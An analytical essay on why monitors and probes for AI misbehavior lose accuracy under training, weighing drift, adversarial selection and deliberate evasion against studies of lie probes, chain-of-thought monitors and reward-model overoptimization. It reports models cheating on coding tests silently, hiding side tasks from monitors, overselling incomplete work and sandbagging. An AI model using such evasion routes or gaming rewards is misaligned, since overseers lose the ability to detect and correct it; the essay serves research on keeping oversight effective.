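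Kwa and his co-authors looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. When they scored tens of thousands of sampled texts, the results looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a large KL divergence, more than 13 nats, but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Misbehavior detectors may be safer still in this respect, since many return a probability between 0 and 1, and a bounded score can't have a heavy tail.

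The assumption of independence is less secure. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and much of the argument depends on it. As long as the noise is independent of conduct, a better answer is more likely than a worse one to clear any given threshold, whatever the distribution of the noise. Selecting on the score alone can waste effort, but it can't make average conduct worse. So if a model trained against a detector ends up misbehaving more than it did at the start, either some other part of the reward favored misbehavior or the detector's errors depended on the model's conduct. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes later attempts to formalize the same boundary between proxies that are useful to optimize and proxies that harm the true goal when optimized.

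### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Extremal failure is the more promising explanation for errors that depend on conduct. Manheim and Garrabrant note that in machine learning it often comes from underfitting. A simple curve fits the available data because the more complicated terms are too small there to notice, but selection then moves the system to where those terms are large. A probe fitted on short, plainly worded lies could fail in the same way if training later makes the model's answers longer or more technical.

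The simplest such change moves all of a detector's scores by the same amount. Suppose scores average 0 for honest answers and 3 for lies, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. The detector flags 1% of honest answers and misses 25% of lies. If training alters the model's style so that every score drops by 1, the detector misses 63% of lies and flags almost no honest answers. If every score rises by 1 instead, it misses only 5% of lies but flags 9% of honest answers. There is no reason to expect a style change to lower scores rather than raise them, so drift should produce false alarms about as readily as misses.

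In both cases the detector still ranks lies above honest answers as well as it did before. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.98 before and after the shift, and the developer could repair it by moving the threshold.

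Real detectors can be even more sensitive to small shifts. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. If the threshold stayed at the first setting and scores drifted down by the gap between the two, the probe would go from missing 43% of falsifying runs to missing 81%, even without any training against it.

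*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the Gemini model's activity while it processes a user's prompt. The probes detect misuse by people rather than misbehavior by the model, but the statistical problem is the same. Google DeepMind trained several designs on short prompts, tested them on very long ones, and found errors in both directions. One probe, which takes a weighted average over the prompt, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, but flagged none of the long harmless prompts. Another, which adds up the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, compared with about 1% of short ones.

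Averaging scores across a prompt dilutes a short harmful request surrounded by harmless code. Taking the highest score avoids that, but the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments), which probably left many opportunities for a high score by chance. As a result, on long prompts the averaging detector missed nearly all the attacks, and the highest-score detector raised too many false alarms to be useful. When Kramár and colleagues trained the averaging probe on long prompts as well, it missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, though training cost 22 times as much. This fits the drift explanation, which predicts that better data will fix the defect.

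Style alone can have a similar effect on lie detection. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers that Google's Gemma 3 models gave under instructions to be honest or to deceive. The probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.993 on plain answers, but averaged 0.485, no better than guessing, across eight styles that included pirate talk and sarcasm. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four.

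Part of that recovery came from the new probe reading a different layer of the network. At that layer, a probe fitted only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the unfamiliar styles, so much of the collapse came from the choice of layer. The probes also gave equally high scores when a model had been told to lie but answered correctly. They seem to have detected the instruction to deceive, which accompanied lying in the data, rather than lying itself.

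The most striking case looks like concealment. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model on a game in which it learns a secret bit and is rewarded for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. He fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either one. With rivals, the two are opposites. On a model that lied to rivals every time, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly backward.

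No probe was used in the training, although that figure alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. New probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the bit perfectly. The experiment is artificial, since the prompt states the bit and the new probes may just read a stored copy of it. They also had about twice as many training examples. Even so, the experiment shows that a score far below chance does not prove concealment.

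Selection can still play a part, because a reward that includes the detector's score can favor the new misses over the new false alarms. Extremal failure is a complete explanation only if the reward excludes the detector's score or the new misses follow no pattern that a model could learn.

### Whether anything in training thinks back

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that the security mindset is a poor guide to machine learning. Few fields resemble computer security, he wrote, and intuitions from other fields have repeatedly failed in machine learning. Classical statistics, for example, wrongly suggested that very large networks would memorize their training data and fail on anything new.

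Pope's main reason is that training, unlike security, has no adversary. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. But if a training method gives a model good values 99% of the time, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) doesn't adapt to defeat the method next time. He accepts that users attack models and that a badly misaligned model would itself be an adversary, but the possibility of creating such a model later doesn't make present training adversarial.

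He also denies that good values require perfect robustness. Enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bad. He judges a system by whether it moves toward or away from the situations that would corrupt it. By this reasoning, a model that cares about honesty could have a detector with many blind spots and never exploit them.

One reader of Pope's post wrote that computer security is different because the system thinks back. Pope replied that the laws governing training don't think back. The reader accepted that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but pointed out that it still searches possible programs for one that scores well, so whoever sets up the search has to think about what it will return.

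Their agreement on that narrow point doesn't rule out adversarial selection, because the selection model in the previous section doesn't require an opponent that reasons about the detector. Pope's 99% comparison holds for a method whose failures get no extra reward. If a detector misses 1% of lies and those lies get more reward than the truth, gradient descent stays the same but the model's outputs change, so the 99% figure describes only the starting model. His objection is a good reason not to assume deliberate evasion whenever a detector fails, but a weak argument against selection once the detector's score is part of the reward.

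Pope has a better reply on what a penalty teaches. He argues that large models trained on vast amounts of text tend to generalize from limited feedback as people intended, and he cites a language model that relied less on superficial shortcuts the longer its initial training lasted. If the same holds for honesty, the generalization coefficient R would be high, though nobody can settle that by argument.

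### Every training method relies on proxies

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Gemini probe study, who argues that everything developers already do to train models applies optimization pressure to some proxy for good behavior. RLHF relies on human ratings, and Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, relies on an AI judge that compares answers against written principles. Training a model to imitate approved answers uses those answers as a proxy for good conduct in general.

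By convention, developers may train on a model's behavior but should not train on its chain of thought, and few train on its internal activity. Nanda writes, "I see no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". He thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that researchers don't yet have, and one kind of detector may break while another survives. He expects gradient descent to find the easiest solution, so a detector only needs to make evasion harder to learn than honest behavior.

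Experience with RLHF gives this argument some weight. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's post noted that many reward models are in effect probes on a network's last layer, and that training against them hasn't visibly ruined other ways of reading a model's internal activity.

But some recorded failures are the kind that selection would produce. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is broadly optimistic, yet it accepts that current models have systematic faults, including overselling incomplete work, playing down problems and making failures less obvious. All of these make work look better to a judge than it is. They could be ordinary errors that more varied training data would remove, but they are also the faults that would remain after raters penalized the ones they noticed.

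A critic replied that Nanda had overlooked the reason for the convention. A developer who trains only on behavior can still check the result against the chain of thought, and then against internal activity. If the developer also trains on internal activity and the signs of misbehavior disappear, there may be no detector left to distinguish improvement from concealment. The critic also complained that companies tend to assume a method is safe until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that interpretability covers many techniques, which need not all fail together. His post had already questioned whether interpretability is useful as a final check yet, since he didn't trust any existing lie detector. They disagree mainly about who should have to show that a particular detector still works after training, and less about how proxies fail.

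### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations, although each has enough freedom to absorb some awkward results.

| Situation | Ordinary Goodhart drift | Adversarial selection | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector plays no part in training or selection | Accuracy can still fall as behavior changes, through false alarms as well as misses | Misses do not concentrate in the blind spots, except by coincidence | Misses can rise if the model knows or guesses that something monitors it |
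| More optimization | Scores overstate true conduct by a slowly growing margin, and unfamiliar behavior adds errors in either direction | Undetected misbehavior stays rare, then spreads quickly if it pays better than honesty | Misses may jump once the model understands the detector, with no steady relation to the amount of training |
| A better detector | Errors shrink, and more varied data repair much of the damage | Evasion comes later, or never if training doesn't find a blind spot that pays | The improvement helps only where the model fails to anticipate it |
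| A more capable model | No fixed direction | Evasion grows if the model produces more kinds of undetected misbehavior, and shrinks if honest work now earns as much | Evasion grows, because the model must represent the detector and plan around it |
| A held-out detector | It exposes the first detector's lucky errors, but fails too if the same change in behavior affects both | It catches what the first detector misses, unless the two share blind spots | It may fail as well, if the model hides from monitoring in general |

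All three explanations predict a rising miss rate for a detector that developers train against, so that result alone can't distinguish between them. Drift and selection also both predict that a held-out detector with unrelated errors should catch misbehavior the first one misses, but they differ on how much. In the best-of-ten example, which involved only noise, a perfect check would have found lies in 0.15% of answers instead of 10%. Under strong selection, it could find more misbehavior than before training began.

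When the detector isn't used in training, drift is likely to be confused with deliberate evasion. False alarms help distinguish the two, because a model that is hiding misbehavior has no reason to make its honest work look suspicious. Another test is to change what the model believes about being monitored while keeping the task the same, which should affect deliberate evasion a great deal and drift very little.

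Capability alone is a poor test of the two explanations, since drift makes no firm prediction about its effect and selection could push in either direction. Detection may get easier as models grow. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes for falsehood on nine models and found that every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. This counts against any simple rule that stronger models are harder to read. But the probes were not part of the models' training, so the result doesn't show what those models would do under pressure from a detector.

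The most useful comparison is between two training runs that are alike except that one includes the detector's score in the reward as a penalty. Changes in style and subject matter should affect both runs, so misses that appear only in the run with the penalty point to selected noise or adversarial selection. Separating the two requires a trustworthy count of all misbehavior, flagged or not. Undetected misbehavior should usually be rarer than in the run without the penalty if the penalty selects only noise, but it should be more common if training has moved the model into the detector's blind spots.

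## Whether detectors fail when nothing trains against them

When a detector loses accuracy during training that never uses its score, selection against that detector can't be the cause. Such training is therefore the cleanest test for ordinary Goodhart drift and a baseline for training that does use the score.

Google has made a small comparison of training with and without direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a training run, separate from any production model, that applied this pressure. Over the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (solutions that earn reward by cheating) that were silent, meaning that the reasoning never mentioned them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of solutions that tend to accompany hacking also became 26% more common. If those features track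 the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model wrote about fell by a tenth. In a comparable run after Google stopped making the thoughts visible in training, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start.

Adversarial selection predicts an increase in undetected misbehavior, and the second run suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the increase. That evidence is indirect, because a model could write about hacking at a constant rate and still hack silently more often if hacking became more common overall.

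### Losses with no detector and no reward

Chains of thought can become less informative even when training uses no reward. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions to math problems, with reasoning that another model had rewritten in various styles. None of the examples involved misbehavior or monitoring. They then gave the fine-tuned model a hidden side task alongside its main one and had a chain-of-thought monitor look for signs of it.

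The measure, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged). A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. The average score was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the fine-tuned one, although nobody had told either model to hide anything.

Yong and colleagues set the monitor's threshold separately for each model, aiming to flag 5% of innocent cases. If the true negative rate was close to 95%, the averages imply that the miss rate rose from about 1% to about 28%. Moving the threshold would not repair this loss, because the fine-tuned model often completed the side task without mentioning it, which left no evidence in the text. This differs from the earlier example, where a change of style shifted every score by the same amount and a new threshold would be enough. Because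 the false positive rate was held near 5%, any loss of accuracy had to appear as misses, so the experiment can't show whether the change would otherwise have produced false alarms too.

The fine-tuning seems to have made the model better at adjusting its reasoning on request, an ability called chain-of-thought controllability. Yong and colleagues set out to build a model with unusually high controllability, but they don't know why practice with styles had such broad effects. Monitorability fell less when the side task required written reasoning. On physics side tasks, for example, the fine-tuned model scored 0.07 below the original when it had to reason in writing and 0.16 below when it could solve the task without writing anything down. Prompting the model to be open restored monitorability to about the original level on one test and raised it above that level on another.

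Such a recovery is little evidence of whether drift or selection caused the loss, even though better data should be able to repair drift. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that used no labels for bad behavior and no feedback from a monitor. It substantially restored monitorability both in models that had learned to compress their reasoning and in models that had trained under direct pressure from a monitor.

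### Pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data

Yong and colleagues chose their training data to study a risk. OpenAI has looked for similar changes in the ordinary stages of building a model. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and controllability. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

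| Factor | What the OpenAI study found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Training on it can increase controllability |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. It is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as if choosing evenly among eight tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), collects evidence for the same link and argues that lower perplexity reliably makes models better able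 to work without verbalizing. On architecture, the post cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network passes its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next token.

Korbak and colleagues argued that models have to use the chain of thought as working memory only when a task is hard enough. As a model learns to do more without writing, fewer kinds of misbehavior leave a trace that a chain-of-thought monitor could read. This can happen without any detector being involved, and it should mostly produce misses, whereas a change of style could raise a detector's scores as easily as lower them. But better unwritten reasoning doesn't give the model a reason to favor misbehavior that the monitor would miss.

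Cost also gives developers a reason to choose models that are harder to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. A developer who picks the cheaper option is selecting for shorter reasoning, even if nobody at the company wants less oversight.

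The findings on controllability are mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly as models received more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both may be right about different models and training methods, but then reinforcement learning doesn't consistently raise or lower controllability.

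*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether more controllable models are harder to monitor. The experiment by Yong and colleagues gives one clear example in which they are, but Inc. Russia reports that in OpenAI's separate tests, more controllable models were no better at getting past monitoring.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. This is a reason to expect drift, but it doesn't measure drift directly. OpenAI has also said that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, but comparing two finished models can't show which of the four factors was responsible.

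### Training that makes reasoning easier to monitor

If drift has no built-in direction, some training should make detectors work better. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that some does, at least for a while. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines whether an answer is right. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on math, code, science or instruction following, and on mixtures of these, for 800 steps. They rewarded only correctness and format.

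To measure monitorability, they added hints to test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. The gains below are changes in g-mean², averaged over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change in steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
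| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are partly luck because they use the best of several noisy checkpoint scores. The later changes are measured from that same checkpoint, so the contrast between early and late training is probably smaller than it looks. Still, a late decline would fit earlier work that Xiong and colleagues cite, in which monitorability often leveled off or fell during long runs.

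Monitorability also fell in some cases that the averages don't show. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder on code and on a test for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The same kind of reward, with no detector in it, could raise or lower monitorability depending on the training data. This is the best evidence here for drift in the strict sense, because the detector performed better in some cases and worse in others without any change in whether the reward favored evasion.

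Better task performance did not explain the gains. The correlation between capability and monitorability was weak, and its sign differed between models and subjects. Instruction-following data helped more consistently. When Xiong and colleagues first trained on the other three subjects and then added 600 steps of instruction following, Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 without that data. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. Those runs lasted 1,200 steps in total, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

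Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. The gains therefore don't prove that the models had become more candid. The hints were part of the prompt, so a model that attends to the prompt more closely may mention them more often for that reason alone. It might not mention a form of cheating that it thought of itself.

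### A KL penalty that hides cheating

A team at the UK AI Security Institute found a case in which detectors consistently came to miss more misbehavior, even though the reward contained no monitor. They trained open-weight models by reinforcement learning on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The test environment had three flaws that allowed cheating. The prompt described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them, but the reward depended only on passing the tests, and the models learned to cheat.

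The team then compared runs with and without a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model close to its starting point. In three runs with Olmo 3 32B, the penalty consistently made the reasoning less likely to match the cheating in the code. With Qwen 2.5 32B, mismatches were already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The penalty had a weight of 0.02 and made up only about 2 to 3% of the training loss.

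The team's explanation depends on whether a model needs to think about a hack to find it. If it does, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the reasoning that led to the hack, and the reasoning describes what the model is doing. If it doesn't, the reward keeps the hack in the code without reinforcing any reasoning about it, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward what the starting model would have written, which is an innocent attempt at the problem. The measurements fit this account, since the reasoning stayed much closer to the starting model in the runs where it didn't match the code.

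Suppose a starting model plans a hack in 0.1% of its attempts and carries out 90% of those plans. In the other attempts it cheats 1% of the time, without mentioning it. Open cheating then makes up 0.09% of all attempts and silent cheating about 1%, so 92% of the cheating is silent. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the ideal policy under KL-penalized training, given earlier, multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If training makes cheating nearly universal, 92% of it will still be silent.

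In this idealized case, the KL penalty preserves a blind spot that the starting model already had, and the reward makes the model cheat far more often within it. The penalty would also keep a model planning its hacks openly if it usually did so at the start. Without the penalty, the share of hacks planned openly can change. In the Olmo experiments without it, the reasoning mostly came to describe the hacks.

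This explanation is incomplete, because when the team applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of mismatches fell by only about half. If the pull on the reasoning were the whole cause, the mismatches should have ended. The change should even have favored open planning, because a model that has just planned a hack is more likely to write one, so the penalty on the code would be smaller. Adding a small penalty for mismatches did make the reasoning match the code, but that penalty came from the same kind of judge that measured the mismatches, which puts a detector back into training.

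The experiment was also small and somewhat artificial. The same three hacks worked on every problem, the models had information about them in advance, and a language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code. It is unclear whether AI companies use KL penalties in their main training runs. The other condition seems easier to meet, since in a separate check Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known hacks without reasoning about them first.

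This result doesn't fit either explanation of evasion neatly. The reward never depended on what a monitor could detect, which rules out selection against the monitor. But the KL penalty favored innocent-looking text, so the change was not neutral. Cundy and Gleave also used a KL penalty in their lie-detector experiments, though there the detector influenced the reward too.

### Probes that seem to lose the truth

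Jayabahu cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which truth probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, got worse during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although nothing in the training optimized against them. On unfamiliar subjects, the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. The standard deviation was 0.261, so with only four models the true average could easily be at or above chance, though a probe at chance would still be useless as a detector.

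Jayabahu's own game of telling a secret bit to allies and lying about it to rivals, described earlier, shows that labeling alone can produce such a score. When a probe is fitted only on allies, its labels match both the true bit and the answer the game prescribes. With rivals, those two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. The score of 0.006 for the truth is therefore the same result as 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

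The result held for models from three families. In five versions of the experiment where training had made the model lie to rivals almost every time, probes fitted only on conversations with allies scored between 0 and 0.056, while probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 in all five.

A second source of error is how researchers compare conditions. They can fit a new probe for each prompt or checkpoint (a refitted probe) or fit one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them (a frozen probe). If a refitted probe scores lower, the model's activity may have changed, or the new probe may detect a different feature.

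Jayabahu tested this by keeping Llama 3.1 8B's weights fixed and giving it 15 instructions to deceive rivals. He fitted the probe under one instruction, froze it, and tested it on the other 14.

| | Lowest AUROC with rivals | Highest AUROC with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each instruction | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Frozen | 0.875 | 1.000 |

Under one instruction, both probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both would have passed the usual test on data similar to the training data. Differences in the rate of lying don't explain the range of scores. Two instructions produced lies to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080 respectively.

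Someone who refitted a probe at every checkpoint could therefore report a collapse that never happened inside the model. But freezing the probe can mislead too. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe fitted on the simpler game and then frozen fell to 0.282, while one refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both frozen and refitted probes.

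He did not reproduce the failures that Taufeeque and colleagues found, so he can't say whether labeling explains them. His main experiments use only one game with one-token answers. Also, a probe may recover the bit even if the model doesn't use it. When he pushed his main reward-trained model's activations in the direction the successful probe had found, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

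The better probe is also of limited practical use because it needs labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer may have none if nobody has caught the model yet. A probe that scores lies as less deceptive than honest statements will miss the lies, regardless of why it scores them that way.

### How pressure on outputs can reach the reasoning

Some selection remains even when developers leave a detector out of the reward. Developers almost always reward outputs, and the same weights produce both the output and the reasoning, so a model that learns to leave suspicious remarks out of its code may also stop writing them in its chain of thought. Yong and colleagues list output-only supervision, which Drori and colleagues studied in 2025, among the known causes of obscured reasoning.

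A detector can also fail for a statistical reason that doesn't depend on shared habits. Suppose a model cheats 100 times with a written plan and 100 times without one. An output monitor flags 60% of the planned cheating and 20% of the unplanned cheating, perhaps because planned cheating is more elaborate. If the developer discards every flagged case, 40 planned and 80 unplanned cases remain. A chain-of-thought monitor that catches all planned cheating and nothing else would then miss 67% of the remaining cases, up from 50% before the filtering, even though nobody ever used its score.

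On this view, selection against one detector can look like drift in another. The effect reverses if planning makes cheating less conspicuous, because the output monitor would then remove more of the unplanned cases. The direction of the effect depends on whether the two detectors tend to miss the same cases or different ones, and developers would have to measure this.

Indirect pressure can't account for every loss described here. Yong and colleagues used no reward, so their result shows that a detector can lose accuracy without selection by reward. In Jayabahu's test with 15 instructions, the model's weights never changed, so the low scores couldn't have come from training. Xiong and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and format, and monitorability often rose. Google's second run still rewarded outputs, but the model's writing about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence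 that indirect pressure was weak there.

Ordinary drift remains a serious possibility in larger training runs, where human or AI judges reward whatever looks good. But if a detector kept out of training starts to miss more misbehavior, that doesn't prove ordinary drift when the reward also penalizes suspicious outputs. To separate the two causes, a developer could train one model with an output monitor in the reward and another without it, then check both with the same chain-of-thought monitor, which neither was trained against. Even the run without the output monitor would involve selection if the task itself rewarded cheating, as it did in the UK experiment.

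## Whether evasion grows with optimization strength

Ordinary drift and adversarial selection should both get worse as training gets stronger. Drift should gradually widen the gap between a detector's scores and a model's true conduct. Under selection, undetected misbehavior should stay rare at first and then spread quickly. The most systematic measurements of how a proxy's error grows under optimization come from reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer and supply the reward in RLHF. Reward models score general quality rather than misbehavior, but developers optimize against them in much the same way as they would against a detector.

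### How the true score rises and falls

To measure overoptimization, researchers need a true score to compare with the proxy's, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

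With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

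For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The best of 60,000 answers is slightly worse than the best of 100, despite requiring 600 times as many samples. But the decline is slow. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n is unlikely to do much damage in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous one produced. However, under its formula the gain disappears at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, compared with four times for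 best-of-n.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it didn't improve the true score at any given KL divergence, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling also looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence. The improvement in the detector's score may therefore be a better measure of optimization pressure than KL divergence when comparing different ways of training against a detector.

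The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. In the 2022 study, the larger of two policies did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds that the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data as well as on KL divergence.

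### What makes the curve turn down

Gao and colleagues inferred from the eventual decline that well-behaved, independent noise can't be the only error. They attribute part of the shortfall present from the start, which shows up in α, to regressional error. They attribute the later decline, and so most of β, to extremal error. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

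If they are right, fresh data should help with the decline but not with the initial shortfall. They calculate that retraining the proxy k times during a run would add β × d × ln k to the final true score, assuming the coefficients stay the same. Going from one proxy to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" judges its own models too weak for adversarial failure and warns that its laws might break down once models can manipulate a proxy. The fitted curves are therefore not a reliable way to predict deliberate evasion.

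The extremal explanation is plausible, but a falling curve doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that the proxy's error depends on quality, and they mention a simple example of such dependence. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for any answer within one standard deviation of the average, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Working this out for a developer who keeps only the answers above some threshold gives:

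| Threshold on the proxy's score | Share of answers kept | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, and all the answers come from the starting model. Quality still falls after the threshold passes 1, because mediocre answers with lucky scores become much more common than excellent ones. So a decline in the true score is evidence that the proxy's errors depend on what it is scoring, but it doesn't show that the model has begun producing unfamiliar kinds of answers.

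The same ambiguity affects detectors. If a detector's scores for one kind of misbehavior vary widely, strong selection will favor that kind. This is drift if the detector's misses follow no pattern, but adversarial selection if a model can learn which versions of the misbehavior the detector misses.

The smooth measured curves are some evidence for drift in these experiments. Under adversarial selection, the odds of undetected misbehavior relative to honesty are multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so misbehavior that exploits a blind spot should become dominant quite suddenly. But Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and the average would look smooth even if the model suddenly began exploiting a different flaw in the proxy on each prompt, at a different level of optimization pressure.

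### Where a KL penalty stops protecting

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimization strength, but it limits the damage only if very large errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty fails when the error is heavy-tailed. They take all the outputs that the proxy overrates by more than some large amount t and raise the total probability of those outputs to 1/t. This adds at least one point to the average reward. The rarer these outputs were in the starting model, the larger the resulting KL divergence.

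| Probability of an error above t | Cost when t = 100 | Cost when t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed, e^(−t) | 0.94 nats | 1.00 nats |
| Heavy-tailed, 1/t³ | 0.08 nats | 0.002 nats |

With the light tail, gaining the extra point always takes about one nat of KL divergence, however extreme the errors, but with the heavy tail, as in the earlier example, the divergence needed approaches zero as the errors get larger. A stronger penalty can't prevent this, because KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities change, not how bad the newly likely outputs are.

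Other methods of selection have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who discards every output that scores below a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold far enough leaves outputs that are no better on average than unselected ones. They suspect that a fixed cap on KL divergence could be especially harmful, though their argument for this is a toy model rather than a theorem. When the average reward is already high, an AI model can increase it further by making its rare errors more extreme, and sacrificing ordinary quality frees some of the divergence that this requires.

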